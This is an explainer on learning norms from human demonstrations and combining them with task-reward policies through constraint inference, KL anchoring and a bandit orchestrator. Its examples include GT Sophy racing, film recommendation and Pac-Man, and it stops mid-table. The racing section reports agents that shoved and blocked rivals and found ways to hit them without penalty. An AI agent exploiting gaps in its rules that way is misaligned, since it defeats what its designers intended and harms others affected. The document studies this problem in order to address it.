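# Combining reward-maximizing policies with norm policies learned from human demonstrations

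## Why learn norms separately from the task reward?

In reinforcement learning, an agent, a program that acts step by step in an environment, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical signal as it can. The task reward is the signal that scores how well the agent does its assigned job. People usually also expect the agent to follow norms, such as road etiquette, which the task reward may leave out. One remedy is to learn the norms from records of how people behave, then combine them with the pursuit of task reward.

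Car racing is one example of this gap. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) trained an agent called GT Sophy to race in a PlayStation driving game. Its main reward was the distance it advanced along the track between observations, with a bonus for gaining ground on rivals. Neither term covers the etiquette of contact, so the engineers added penalties for collisions. When they removed parts of those penalties to measure their effect, the agent became notably more aggressive. Test drivers and stewards (race referees) judged these versions "much too unsportsmanlike".

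Writing the missing norm by hand was hard. The game detects when two cars touch but not who is to blame, and stewards judge blame in context, under ambiguous rules. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes several attempts. Agents penalized for every collision were sometimes too timid, and one with very large penalties pulled off the road, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove alone. The team next tried to penalize only the collisions that the agent caused, but every version of that rule let the agent hit a rival in some way without a penalty. Just over a week before the first public match, in July 2021, the agents were shoving and blocking so much that testers expected them to be thrown out of the event. The version that raced had a small penalty for any contact and larger ones for clear offences. It received two collision infractions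 and a warning, while the human drivers received one infraction.

Hand-written penalties can work, and Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy Five Years On* confirms that GT Sophy never learned from human demonstrations. But the team had a contact signal, stewards to consult and expert drivers to test against, and it still needed several rounds of fixes. Learning a norm also requires data. The team considered training a classifier to assign blame but dropped the idea because it lacked labelled collisions.

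Leaving norms out can also hurt task performance. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) compares two agents trained in a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. The first received only task reward, while the second was also rewarded for being predictable, aligning its values with the other player's and taking account of who held the advantage. The second agent performed about as well as language models prompted with the same principles, and the first did not. When success depends on other people's cooperation, following norms need not reduce reward.

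### Rewards, policies and values

The usual mathematical model of such an agent is the Markov decision process. It has five parts, $(S, A, T, R, \gamma)$:

- $S$ is the set of states, or situations. For a racing agent, a state includes the speed and position of its own car and of the cars nearby.
- $A$ is the set of actions. GT Sophy sets its steering and its throttle or brake ten times a second.
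- $T(s,a,s') = \Pr(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this probability depends on the current state and action alone, whatever came before.
- $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for that step.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Written $\pi(a \mid s)$, it gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The agent's aim is to find a policy with a high discounted return, which is the sum of all rewards from time $t$ onward, each shrunk by how far off it lies:

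$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k}, s_{t+k+1})$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, as 9 one step later and as 8.1 a step after that.

The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$$

The Q-value does the same for a state together with an action. It is the return to expect if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows its policy afterwards:

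$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$$

An agent that knows the Q-values of the best possible policy needs only to pick the action with the highest one. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates them from experience. After each step the agent compares its old estimate $Q(s,a)$ with the reward $r$ it just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, and moves the estimate by a fraction $\alpha$ of the difference:

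$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

These formulas show why an agent trained on task reward alone breaks norms. A norm violation lowers a Q-value only if it lowers some later reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car is stuck behind a slower rival. Waiting yields 10 metres in each of the next three steps, while nudging the rival aside yields 8, 14 and 14. With $\gamma = 0.9$, waiting has a value of 27.1 and nudging 31.9, so the agent nudges. A penalty of 5 at the moment of contact would lower the value of nudging to 26.9, and the agent would wait. On a stretch of track where a nudge gains twice as much, the same penalty would be too small to prevent it.

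A reward policy is trained only to maximize the task reward. A norm policy is learned from demonstrations and is meant to follow the norms.

### Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions a person, or sometimes a program, took in them, $(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_L)$. It contains no rewards. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe learning from such records as a Markov decision process with the reward function removed. Their example is ALVINN, an early self-driving system whose designers had it mimic human drivers because good driving is hard to express as a reward.

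Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the action that the demonstrator took in each situation. Given a set $D$ of recorded state–action pairs, it looks for the policy that assigns those actions the highest probability:

$$\pi_{\text{BC}} = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\,[\log \pi(a \mid s)]$$

This is ordinary supervised learning, like training a program to label pictures. It needs no reward and no further contact with the environment.

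Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain a set of demonstrations. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) uses a common version that writes the unknown reward as a weighted sum of features, $\hat{R}_w(s,a,s') = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s,a,s')$. A feature $\phi_i$ might be 1 when two cars touch and 0 otherwise. The algorithm guesses weights, trains a policy on the resulting reward, and compares how often each feature occurs under that policy and in the demonstrations, with later steps discounted. If cars touch far more often under the trained policy than in the demonstrations, the algorithm lowers the weight on contact. Many sets of weights can fit the same demonstrations, and an early algorithm by Abbeel and Ng leaves the designer to choose among several candidates. The learned reward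 cannot include a norm that none of the features describes.

Behavioral cloning yields a policy directly, whereas inverse reinforcement learning yields a reward that the agent must then use for reinforcement learning. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that this second step assumes the agent can interact with the environment. The benefit is a norm reward that can score how well an action respects the norms, even in situations the demonstrators never met.

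KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same actions,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and its value depends on their order. If human drivers nudge a rival in 1% of cases and an agent does so in 50%, then, with natural logarithms, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{human}\,\|\,\text{agent})$ is about 0.64, while $\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{human})$ is about 1.61. The second is larger because it averages over what the agent does, and the agent often does what people rarely do. The second would be infinite if people never nudged.

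The order of the arguments in the KL divergence also matters in training. When the agent's policy cannot match the human policy exactly, minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\text{human}\,\|\,\text{agent})$ tends to spread it over everything people do, while minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{human})$ often concentrates it on a few of their habits. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) calls these behaviours "mode-covering" and "mode-seeking". Behavioural cloning is mode-covering because, with enough data, maximizing the probability of the recorded actions is the same as minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\text{human}\,\|\,\text{agent})$ in the recorded situations.

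### Imitating people outright

If demonstrations reflect the norms, the simplest plan is to copy the demonstrators and ignore task reward. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other embodied systems, notes that policies trained on human demonstrations have solved tasks that the competing reinforcement-learning methods could not. Imitation alone may be enough when the demonstrators do the task as well as anyone needs and their demonstrations cover the situations the agent will meet.

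Imitation gives up, among other things, the chance to do better than people. Sun and van der Schaar observe that a policy learned from a fixed set of records stays within what those records contain. Wurman and colleagues report that GT Sophy was faster than 95% of the human players in their reference data within a day or two of training, and that it kept cutting tenths of a second from its lap times for at least nine more days. A policy cloned from those players would have copied their lap times as well as their driving etiquette.

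A clone also has trouble recovering from its own mistakes. A small error takes it into a situation slightly unlike the recorded ones, where its next prediction is worse, so errors compound. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with continuous actions, such as steering angles, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a physical system that is stable by itself. Demonstrations with good coverage prevent this, and more complex policies may help. In DAgger, an older method, the expert labels the situations that the learner itself gets into, which requires an expert on call. A cloned norm policy is therefore least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where an agent most needs guidance.

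### The case for two policies

Noothigattu and colleagues ask why an agent shouldn't use the norm policy for every decision if it is the safer one. Their first answer is that demonstrators may be good at showing what to avoid but poor at showing how to score. For example, in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, Rossi and Mattei (2018) describe a film recommender for which a parent marks examples of films a child may or may not watch, and the child's ratings serve as the task reward. The parent's examples are the right source for the boundary, but they contain almost nothing about which of the permitted films the child will enjoy. Noothigattu and colleagues add that an agent free to mix the two policies may find behaviour that respects the norms and outscores every demonstration. Their own experiment, on the arcade game Pac-Man, is an easy test of the argument because the demonstrator was a trained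 program that already played well.

Another reason is that demonstrations don't cover every part of a domain. Some parts are too dangerous or too hard to model for people to record demonstrations, and others are too dull to be worth recording. A reward policy can learn by trial and error what to do in these parts. This seems right for the dull parts, but in the dangerous ones trial and error is itself risky. The norm policy also has no examples to learn from there, so the agent relies on task reward where a violation might do the most harm.

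Noothigattu and colleagues also value being able to see whether the task or the norms produced a given action. An observer cannot tell when one network has learned both, but can when there are two policies and a record of which one acted. The researchers concede that the policies themselves may remain opaque. People also usually demonstrate a norm while doing a job, so a policy learned from them pursues that job too. The more it does so, the less an observer can learn from the record about whether the norms produced an action.

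Learning norms separately makes them easier to update. Rossi and Mattei leave open how an agent's ethical boundary can adapt when norms differ between cultures and change over time. If the norms are in a separate component, a designer can relearn them from new demonstrations without changing the reward policy, although whatever combines the two may need retraining.

### Where the task and the norms can meet

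Having learned the norms separately, the designer still has to bring them together with the task. The procedure that decides how far each determines the next action is the arbitration rule, and it can enter at several points. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, sorted published work on ethical behaviour in reinforcement learning by the component that researchers changed. They list 22 papers under the reward function and 8 under the policy, with a handful under the value function, the training objective and other parts such as the set of actions. Noothigattu and colleagues distinguish combination in the data, in the reward and at the policy. For the methods that use demonstrations, five stages cover the ground, from the earliest to the latest:

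1. In the data, the designer mixes demonstrations generated by the reward policy with the human ones, and learns a single reward and then a single policy from the mixture.
2. In the reward, the designer adds a norm reward to the task reward and trains one policy on the sum.
3. In the training of the policy, the designer penalizes the agent for departing from an anchor policy, a fixed copy of human behaviour, usually with a KL divergence as the measure of distance.
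4. Between finished policies, an orchestrator, which is a learned component, picks at each step whether the reward policy or the norm policy acts.
5. In the choice of each action, the designer changes the action probabilities of an agent directly, a technique called policy shaping, which can work even after training has ended.

The later the task and the norms are combined, the longer a designer can inspect or replace each one separately. Most of these methods also need a trade-off weight, which sets how much norms count against task reward. Noothigattu and colleagues note that a similar weight can be used whether the two are combined in the data, in the reward or between policies. A designer who thinks some norms should never be traded for task reward can rank those norms above it instead of using a weight.

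## How can a norm be separated from the task the demonstrators were doing?

A policy cloned from human demonstrations copies the demonstrators' task as well as their norms, because the same recorded actions serve both. A commuter who keeps to the speed limit, for example, is also trying to get to work. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem. When Noothigattu and colleagues inferred a reward from Pac-Man games in which the player avoided eating ghosts, the result heavily penalized eating ghosts but also rewarded eating dots and winning. Adding such a signal to the task reward rewards part of the task twice. Worse, an agent with a different task learns to pursue the demonstrators' task along with their norms.

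### One record, many explanations

Suppose ten people walk from a station to a market. A footbridge takes two minutes, the main road takes four, and a hill path takes eight. All ten take the main road.

Nobody used the footbridge, perhaps because a sign forbids it, its gate is locked, or it charges a toll that nobody thought worth paying. The hill path's slowness is enough to explain why nobody used it. The records show a count of zero in every case.

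Many reward functions fit the records equally well. One gives points for arriving early and subtracts a large penalty for crossing the footbridge, while another subtracts a toll instead. A third gives points for every step on the main road, whether or not people reach the market. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) points out that a reward of zero everywhere also fits, because it makes every policy optimal. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that rewards and prohibitions can substitute for each other, so different combinations explain the same demonstrations.

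The explanations lead to different behavior when the agent has a new errand, such as an urgent delivery. An agent that learned the toll would accept it and cross. An agent that learned a prohibition would go around by the road. An agent that learned to like the main road would keep walking back and forth along it.

### Inferring the fewest prohibitions

Scobee and Sastry take the task reward as known and infer only the prohibitions. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) justify this division by arguing that most jobs amount to doing one thing while not doing various others, and that the thing to be done is often easy to write as a reward. In their example, which is close to the one above, the expert takes the longer of two bridges because a lion sits on the shorter one, and the lion is missing from the simulator in which the agent trains.

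The procedure, called constraint inference, starts from a prediction of what people would do if only the task mattered. It assumes that people choose better-paying paths more often, though not always. If $\xi$ is a whole path, $R(\xi)$ its total task reward and $C$ the set of prohibitions, then

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)} \;\text{ if } C \text{ permits } \xi, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\text{permitted } \xi} e^{R(\xi)}$$

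The task reward and the demonstrations are fixed, so a new prohibition can change the probability of the demonstrations in only two ways. If it rules out a path that somebody took, the probability falls to zero. Otherwise it reduces $Z(C)$, and every demonstration becomes more probable. The best prohibition is therefore the one that excludes the paths with the highest total predicted probability without excluding any path that somebody took.

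In the market example, let the task reward be minus the number of minutes. (The numbers are invented.)

| Route | Task reward | Predicted share, no prohibition | Taken by | Predicted share, footbridge forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | −2 | 87.9% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| Main road | −4 | 11.9% | 10 of 10 | 98.2% |
| Hill path | −8 | 0.2% | 0 of 10 | 1.8% |

Without a prohibition, the chance that all ten people take the road is less than one in a billion, and the KL divergence of the prediction from the observed behaviour is 2.13. Forbidding the footbridge reduces the divergence to 0.02, and forbidding the hill path as well would remove only that last 0.02. Scobee and Sastry add prohibitions one at a time and stop when the reduction falls below a threshold; 0.1 worked well in their tests. With that threshold, the algorithm forbids the footbridge but leaves the hill path open, which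 separates a forbidden option from a useless one in a way that counting actions could not.

The stopping rule matters because, if any prohibition is allowed, the formula always fits best when it forbids everything the demonstrators didn't do. Besides adding prohibitions one at a time, a designer can restrict the search to a list of plausible ones or penalize each one added. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes that penalty as a parameter that balances the probability of the demonstrations against the size of the set of prohibitions.

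The method depends on knowing the task reward, and an error in that reward produces a false norm. Suppose the footbridge charges a toll that people value at six minutes, and the designer left it out of the reward. The footbridge's true reward is then −8, so nobody would be expected to use it, and no prohibition is needed to explain why people avoid it. Without the toll, the algorithm forbids the bridge. The task reward also doesn't help to tell a locked gate from a sign. Scobee and Sastry count both as constraints. In their example of a car, one constraint comes from a speed limit and another from a weak engine.

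They also tested the method on people, which is rare in this literature. Sixteen volunteers walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. To get the task reward, the researchers first recorded people crossing the same room without the obstacle and applied inverse reinforcement learning to those walks. The algorithm then identified the obstacle, or enough of its squares that nobody would enter the rest, but it also wrongly marked three free squares as blocked. Recording people without the obstacle neatly isolates the task. A similar control is harder to arrange for a social norm, because people keep following their norms during the control session.

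### From grids to robots

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm examines situations one by one, which is impossible for a robot whose joints move continuously. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of prohibitions with a neural network that outputs, for each situation and action, a number near 1 for "allowed" and near 0 for "forbidden". Training alternates between teaching an agent to collect task reward within the network's current prohibitions and updating the network. Each update raises the network's output on what the demonstrators did and lowers it on what the agent did. A penalty for outputs below 1 keeps the prohibitions few.

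Researchers tested the method on simulated robots that run backwards more easily than forwards, with a hidden rule against going too far back. The agent and one trained with a rival method, adapted from imitation learning, both matched the expert's reward and violation rate, so this test could not show which had learned the rule. The researchers then transferred the learned prohibitions to other agents, a simple point robot with a different task and a four-legged robot with two legs disabled. Agents under the rival's prohibitions never broke the rule, but they earned less reward than an agent trained with no prohibitions, because the rival had also forbidden much that the original robot merely had no reason to do. Matching the demonstrators on their own task therefore does not show that a method has separated the norm from the task.

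Both methods find higher-reward alternatives by letting an agent try them, in simulation or otherwise, and some of those trials are violations. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids this. It assumes that the expert's path is the best of all permitted paths, so any path from the same starting point that would have earned more reward in the long run must break a prohibition somewhere. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) used the same idea for systems whose physics the designer already knows. The 2026 method learns the physics from the demonstrations. It then varies the expert's actions at random over short stretches, simulates the results, keeps the variants that would have earned more reward and trains a network to mark them as forbidden.

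In four simulated mazes with hidden obstacles, the overlap between the inferred and the true forbidden region averaged 0.707, where 1 is a perfect match. ICSDICE, the main earlier method that learns from fixed records, averaged 0.425, and an imitation method averaged 0.379. On five simulated robot tasks, violations fell by 34.6% to 96.8% relative to ICSDICE, although ICSDICE also had 200,000 recorded steps from policies that might break the rules. The agent also earned more reward on two of the tasks. On a four-legged robot, violations fell from an average of 87.5 to 2.8 per thousand steps, and reward fell by about a tenth, from 1,257 to 1,130. ICSDICE's violations varied greatly between runs, so the size of that drop is uncertain. Simulated experts supplied the demonstrations, and they follow the best permitted path much more closely than people do.

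*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) includes an estimate of how safe a situation is in the Q-values, alongside the task reward, rather than producing a hard prohibition. This lets the agent still consider a promising path that has one doubtful step.

### Prohibitions that depend on the demonstrator

Demonstrators avoid forbidden situations and also any situation from which they could no longer avoid a forbidden one. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, with a perfect solver and full coverage, constraint inference recovers this larger region (the "tube" of the title). For example, a driver never hits a tree and never comes within a metre of one at full speed, so we cannot tell from the records which of the two is forbidden.

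The size of the inferred forbidden region depends on the vehicle. Qadri and colleagues simulated two cars driving around a circular obstacle, with about 200 pairs of start and goal for each. The region was clearly larger for the less agile car, which had weak steering and little control over its speed. Prohibitions learned from the agile car suit the less agile one, which only has to work out its own safety margin. Prohibitions learned from the less agile car make the agile one drive more cautiously than it needs to. On a real road, for example, prohibitions learned from loaded trucks would keep a small car at a truck's following distance. The researchers suggest recording several kinds of vehicle and forbidding only what all of them avoid, but they have not tried it.

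### Recording people with different goals

Another remedy is to change the demonstrators rather than the task reward. In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2018) assume that most human behaviour is ethical whatever its goal. Shoppers, joggers and walkers want different things, so whatever they all avoid is probably a norm. Records of such everyday behaviour are also cheaper to gather than records of people doing one job well. Wu and Lin limit the claim to norms that hold regardless of the goal, such as helping an injured person. Their demonstrators were programs that wandered at random while mostly obeying the rules. This is the easiest case, since a program wandering at random has no goal that could be mistaken for a norm.

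*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) combines the two remedies. Its method uses demonstrations of several tasks, with a known reward for each, to search for one set of prohibitions that all the tasks share. The researchers tested it on ten routes through a maze whose walls a simulated robot could walk through for a penalty. From demonstrations of a single route, the method inferred imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten routes. Learning prohibitions from each route separately and then merging them also failed. The method recovered roughly the true walls only when the researchers pooled the demonstrations of all ten routes during learning.

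*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where nobody knows the demonstrators' goals. The researchers mixed unlabelled demonstrations from two simulated walkers, one who liked grass and one who liked rocks, on a grid where both had to avoid water. Their algorithm sorts the paths into groups, infers a reward for each group and looks for prohibitions common to all. On a 5-by-5 grid its error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods. The researchers also ran the algorithm with a single group, which forces one set of preferences on both walkers. Over 50 runs, the error averaged 0.0267 with one group and 0.0233 with two. This gap is much smaller than the variation between runs. Separating the preferences helped little, so most of the gain over the older methods probably comes from something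 else.

Pooling demonstrators with different goals does not always isolate norms, because the demonstrators may also share tastes. If joggers, tourists and shoppers all avoid the footbridge, it may be closed, or it may smell bad. Some norms also depend on a person's role. An ambulance driver is allowed to pass a red light, so a policy learned from all drivers would either make ambulances stop or, if the data included enough ambulances, weaken the rule for everyone else.

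The demonstrations may also cover too few different tasks. To identify the prohibitions exactly, Kim and colleagues need as many distinct optimal experts as there are combinations of situation and action, each constrained by the prohibition. For a 5-by-5 grid with five actions, that is 125 experts. They call this condition strong and offer a weaker one, under which enough randomly sampled tasks will keep the agent nearly as safe as the experts on average over new tasks of the same kind. The number of tasks needed grows with the square of the task's length and quadruples when the tolerated error is halved. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) faces the same problem when inferring rewards. People who pursue their own tasks well stay in the parts of the world that those tasks need, so the records don't cover the rest.

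### Where the demonstrations run out

Kim and colleagues observe that if two sets of prohibitions differ only in situations the experts never visit, the data favour neither. In those situations, an agent follows whatever default its designer built in, knowingly or not.

One default is to infer that whatever the demonstrators didn't do is forbidden. Shah and colleagues' algorithm forbade some ordinary squares only because neither walker had crossed them. Its rate of false prohibitions fell with more demonstrations and rose slightly when the grid grew but the number of demonstrations stayed the same. Kim and colleagues discuss a stricter version by Lindner and colleagues, which counts all unseen behaviour as unsafe and lets the agent only blend the paths it has seen. This version needs no task reward, but the agent may do very badly on a new task.

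The opposite default permits whatever the demonstrations give no evidence against, and searching for the fewest prohibitions has this effect. In one of Scobee and Sastry's simulations, the true rules forbade a diagonal move away from the goal. The algorithm missed this rule because nobody heading for the goal would have made that move. The omission does no harm until the agent gets a goal in that direction. Chou and colleagues showed more generally that safe demonstrations reveal only the part of a constraint that kept a demonstrator from a better result.

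Zhang and colleagues' simulated variants cover some situations the demonstrations miss, but only nearby ones, because the learned physics becomes unreliable further away. When violating a norm is dangerous, forbidding whatever remains unknown seems the better default, even though this lowers task reward when data is sparse.

### When demonstrators slip

Suppose now that one of the ten people does cross the footbridge, in a hurry or by mistake. Forbidding the bridge would give that person's path a probability of zero, so the algorithm infers no prohibition. Yet the other nine avoided the faster route, and if nothing had deterred them, the chance of so few crossings would be about one in 20 million. Scobee and Sastry state that the method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. Shah and colleagues' method has the same limit, and their example of what it cannot represent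 is a speed limit that drivers generally keep but occasionally break. Most social norms are also generally kept but occasionally broken.

A graded norm reward is less sensitive to demonstrators' occasional mistakes. Noothigattu and colleagues made their simulated demonstrator act at random 3% of the time, and inverse reinforcement learning still produced a heavy penalty for eating ghosts, because it matches average frequencies, which a few mistakes barely change. But as in the racing example, a large enough gain in task reward outweighs a graded penalty.

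Demonstrators can also miss a better option that was open to them. Any method that treats a passed-up reward as evidence of a norm will then infer a norm that does not exist. Kim and colleagues tested a mild form of this by adding random noise to the experts' actions. The inferred prohibitions were no longer exact, but the agent trained under them earned more than the noisy expert and was just as safe. Independent noise is easier to average out than ignorance that all the demonstrators share. If no map shows a footbridge, ten newcomers will all take the main road, and the algorithm will infer that the footbridge is forbidden, just as it would if a sign had banned crossing.

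## How does an orchestrator switch between a reward policy and a norm policy?

A norm policy learned from demonstrations may forbid too much or too little, but an agent can still use it alongside a reward policy if something chooses between them at each step. Noothigattu and colleagues use an orchestrator that learns to make this choice by trial and error. They built it from a contextual bandit, a standard model of repeated choice.

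### Bandits and Thompson sampling

The multi-armed bandit problem takes its name from "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A player faces several machines, or arms, with unknown payout rates and wants to win as much as possible over many pulls. Pulling the arm with the best record earns more now, but trying the others may reveal a better one.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three arms. The player has pulled two of them a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 wins, and the third only five times, with two wins. A player who always picks the arm with the best record would keep pulling the first, even though five pulls are too few to rule out that the third is better.

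Thompson sampling chooses each arm with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best arm, given the records so far. For each arm, the player keeps a probability distribution over its possible payout rates. Before every pull, the player draws one rate from each distribution and chooses the arm with the highest draw. In the example, the player pulls the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The player explores less as the records grow and the distributions narrow.

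In a contextual bandit, the player sees a description of the situation before choosing. The description is a list of numbers $c(t)$, called the context, and the best arm may differ from one context to the next. The usual version assumes that the expected reward of arm $k$ is a weighted sum of those numbers:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_k(t) \mid c(t)] = \mu_k^\top c(t)$$

The player learns the weights $\mu_k$ from experience. Thompson sampling works as before, except that the player draws a set of weights for each arm and then computes which arm has the highest expected reward in the current context under those weights.

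Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*, proved that this method's total regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$. Regret in a round is the difference in expected reward between the best arm and the chosen one, and its average shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. The proof assumes that expected reward is a weighted sum of the context features.

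A bandit evaluates each choice only by that round's reward. This suits film recommendations, where one suggestion barely affects the next situation, but not driving or Pac-Man, where each action affects what happens next.

### Recommending films and drug doses under learned norms

*Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) uses a contextual bandit for one-step decisions. Rossi and Mattei describe the Pac-Man orchestrator as an extension of this work to many steps.

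Their agent learns in two phases. In the teaching phase, it chooses an arm and a teacher reveals whether that choice was allowed, so the agent also sees examples of forbidden choices, which ordinary demonstrations don't provide. In the second phase, there is no teacher and the agent receives only task reward. For every arm, it draws one estimate of the task reward and one of how acceptable the choice is, then picks the arm with the highest weighted sum. Balakrishnan and colleagues apply their weight, $\sigma_{online}$, to the task reward, so the trade-off weight used here is $1 - \sigma_{online}$.

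This method blends two scores for each action, while the later orchestrator hands the whole decision to one policy.

The first test used film ratings from MovieLens, a public data set. The researchers took the 100 users with the most ratings and the 1,000 most-rated films, predicted the missing ratings, and gave each user a random age based on US census figures. They wrote rules about which genres suit which age bands. The agent saw one film at a time and chose a user to recommend it to. The results below are averages over five runs of 50,000 recommendations, after 100,000 teaching examples in which the agent chose at random.

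| Trade-off weight | Average regret per recommendation | Violations in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | about 0.18 | 27,654 |
| 0.25 | 0.181 | 2,417 |
| 0.5 | 0.193 | 212 |
| 0.75 | 0.222 | 0 |
| 1 (learned rules only) | 0.277 | 0 |
| An agent told the exact rules | 0.229 | 0 |

A weight of 0.25 removed about 91% of the violations and barely lowered ratings. At 0.75, the agent broke no rules and had slightly lower regret than the agent that was given the exact rules. The difference in regret is probably noise, because the informed agent's regret varied between 0.207 and 0.229 across sets of runs in which nothing relevant to it had changed.

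Obeying the rules reduced reward only slightly, partly because the researchers assigned ages at random, so a user's age was unrelated to their taste. If one user was too young for a horror film, someone old enough among the 100 users would usually enjoy it about as much.

The second test concerned warfarin, a blood thinner that is hard to dose correctly. The agent used 39 facts about each patient to choose a low, medium or high dose, or none, and earned reward for the correct dose. The invented norm forbade warfarin for patients with two particular extra features, so the agent could earn reward from those patients only by breaking the norm. With a trade-off weight of 0.75 and 50,000 teaching examples, the agent matched the regret of an agent that was told the rule, but it still broke the norm about 1,500 times in 20,000 decisions.

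How the agent explored during teaching also affected how well it learned the rules. In the film test, agents that used Thompson sampling during teaching later made 489 violations on average when following the learned rules alone, while agents that had chosen at random made none. A likely reason is that Thompson sampling soon stops trying arms that look bad. This is sensible when mistakes are harmful, but an agent that never tries forbidden options learns little about exactly where the boundary lies.

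### The orchestrator line by line

Noothigattu and colleagues start with two trained policies, a reward policy with value function $V^R$ and a norm policy with value function $V^C$. They trained the norm policy on a norm reward inferred from demonstrations.

The two policies are the arms of a contextual bandit. The context $\Upsilon(s_t)$ is a short list of features of the current state. In Pac-Man it has two entries, a constant 1 and the distance to the nearest ghost that Pac-Man can currently eat. Training then follows these lines:

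1. For each arm $k$, set a matrix $B_k$ to the identity matrix, and set a vector $f_k$ and the estimated weights $\hat\mu_k$ to zero.
2. Observe the starting state.
3. Repeat lines 4 to 9 at every time step.
4. For each arm, draw weights $\tilde\mu_k$ from a normal distribution centred on $\hat\mu_k$, with covariance $v^2 B_k^{-1}$. The constant $v$ sets how widely the draws vary.
5. Pick the arm with the higher predicted signal, $\Upsilon(s_t)^\top \tilde\mu_k$.
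6. Take the action that the chosen policy recommends.
7. Observe the task reward $r^R$, the norm reward $r^C$ and the next state $s_{t+1}$.
8. Compute the training signal for the chosen arm.
9. Add $\Upsilon(s_t)\Upsilon(s_t)^\top$ to that arm's $B_k$, add the context times the signal to its $f_k$, and set $\hat\mu_k = B_k^{-1} f_k$.

Line 9 in effect fits a straight line to all the data observed so far for that arm. As $B_k$ grows, the draws in line 4 vary less and the choice of arm becomes more stable.

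The main novelty is the signal in line 8:

$$r_{k}(t) = \lambda\,\big[r^C + \gamma V^C(s_{t+1})\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\big[r^R + \gamma V^R(s_{t+1})\big]$$

The trade-off weight $\lambda$ ranges from 0 to 1. Each bracket adds this step's reward to the discounted value of the next state, so it estimates a Q-value of the action just taken. A plain bandit would use only the immediate rewards, so it would not account for delayed effects, such as those of a move that has no immediate penalty but leaves Pac-Man cornered.

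At $\lambda = 0$ the signal contains only task reward, which the reward policy maximizes, so the orchestrator should always choose that policy. At $\lambda = 1$ it should always choose the norm policy.

### The Pac-Man experiment

In Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze and eats dots while avoiding ghosts. The player earns 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 point for every step. Colliding with a ghost loses 500 points and ends the game. Two capsules each make the ghosts edible for 40 frames, during which the ghosts move at half speed. Eating a ghost earns 200 points. The norm is "do not eat ghosts," which conflicts directly with maximizing the score.

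The researchers trained a policy to serve as the simulated demonstrator, using the normal rewards plus a penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost. They then applied inverse reinforcement learning to 100 of its games, including the 3% of moves that were random, to learn a norm reward with four features. They rescaled its weights so that their total size roughly matched that of the task reward. The figures in the last column are based on an exact match.

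| Event | Task reward | Learned weight (× 1,000) | Norm reward after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | +10 | +2.84 | +2.7 |
| Winning | +500 | +55.07 | +53 |
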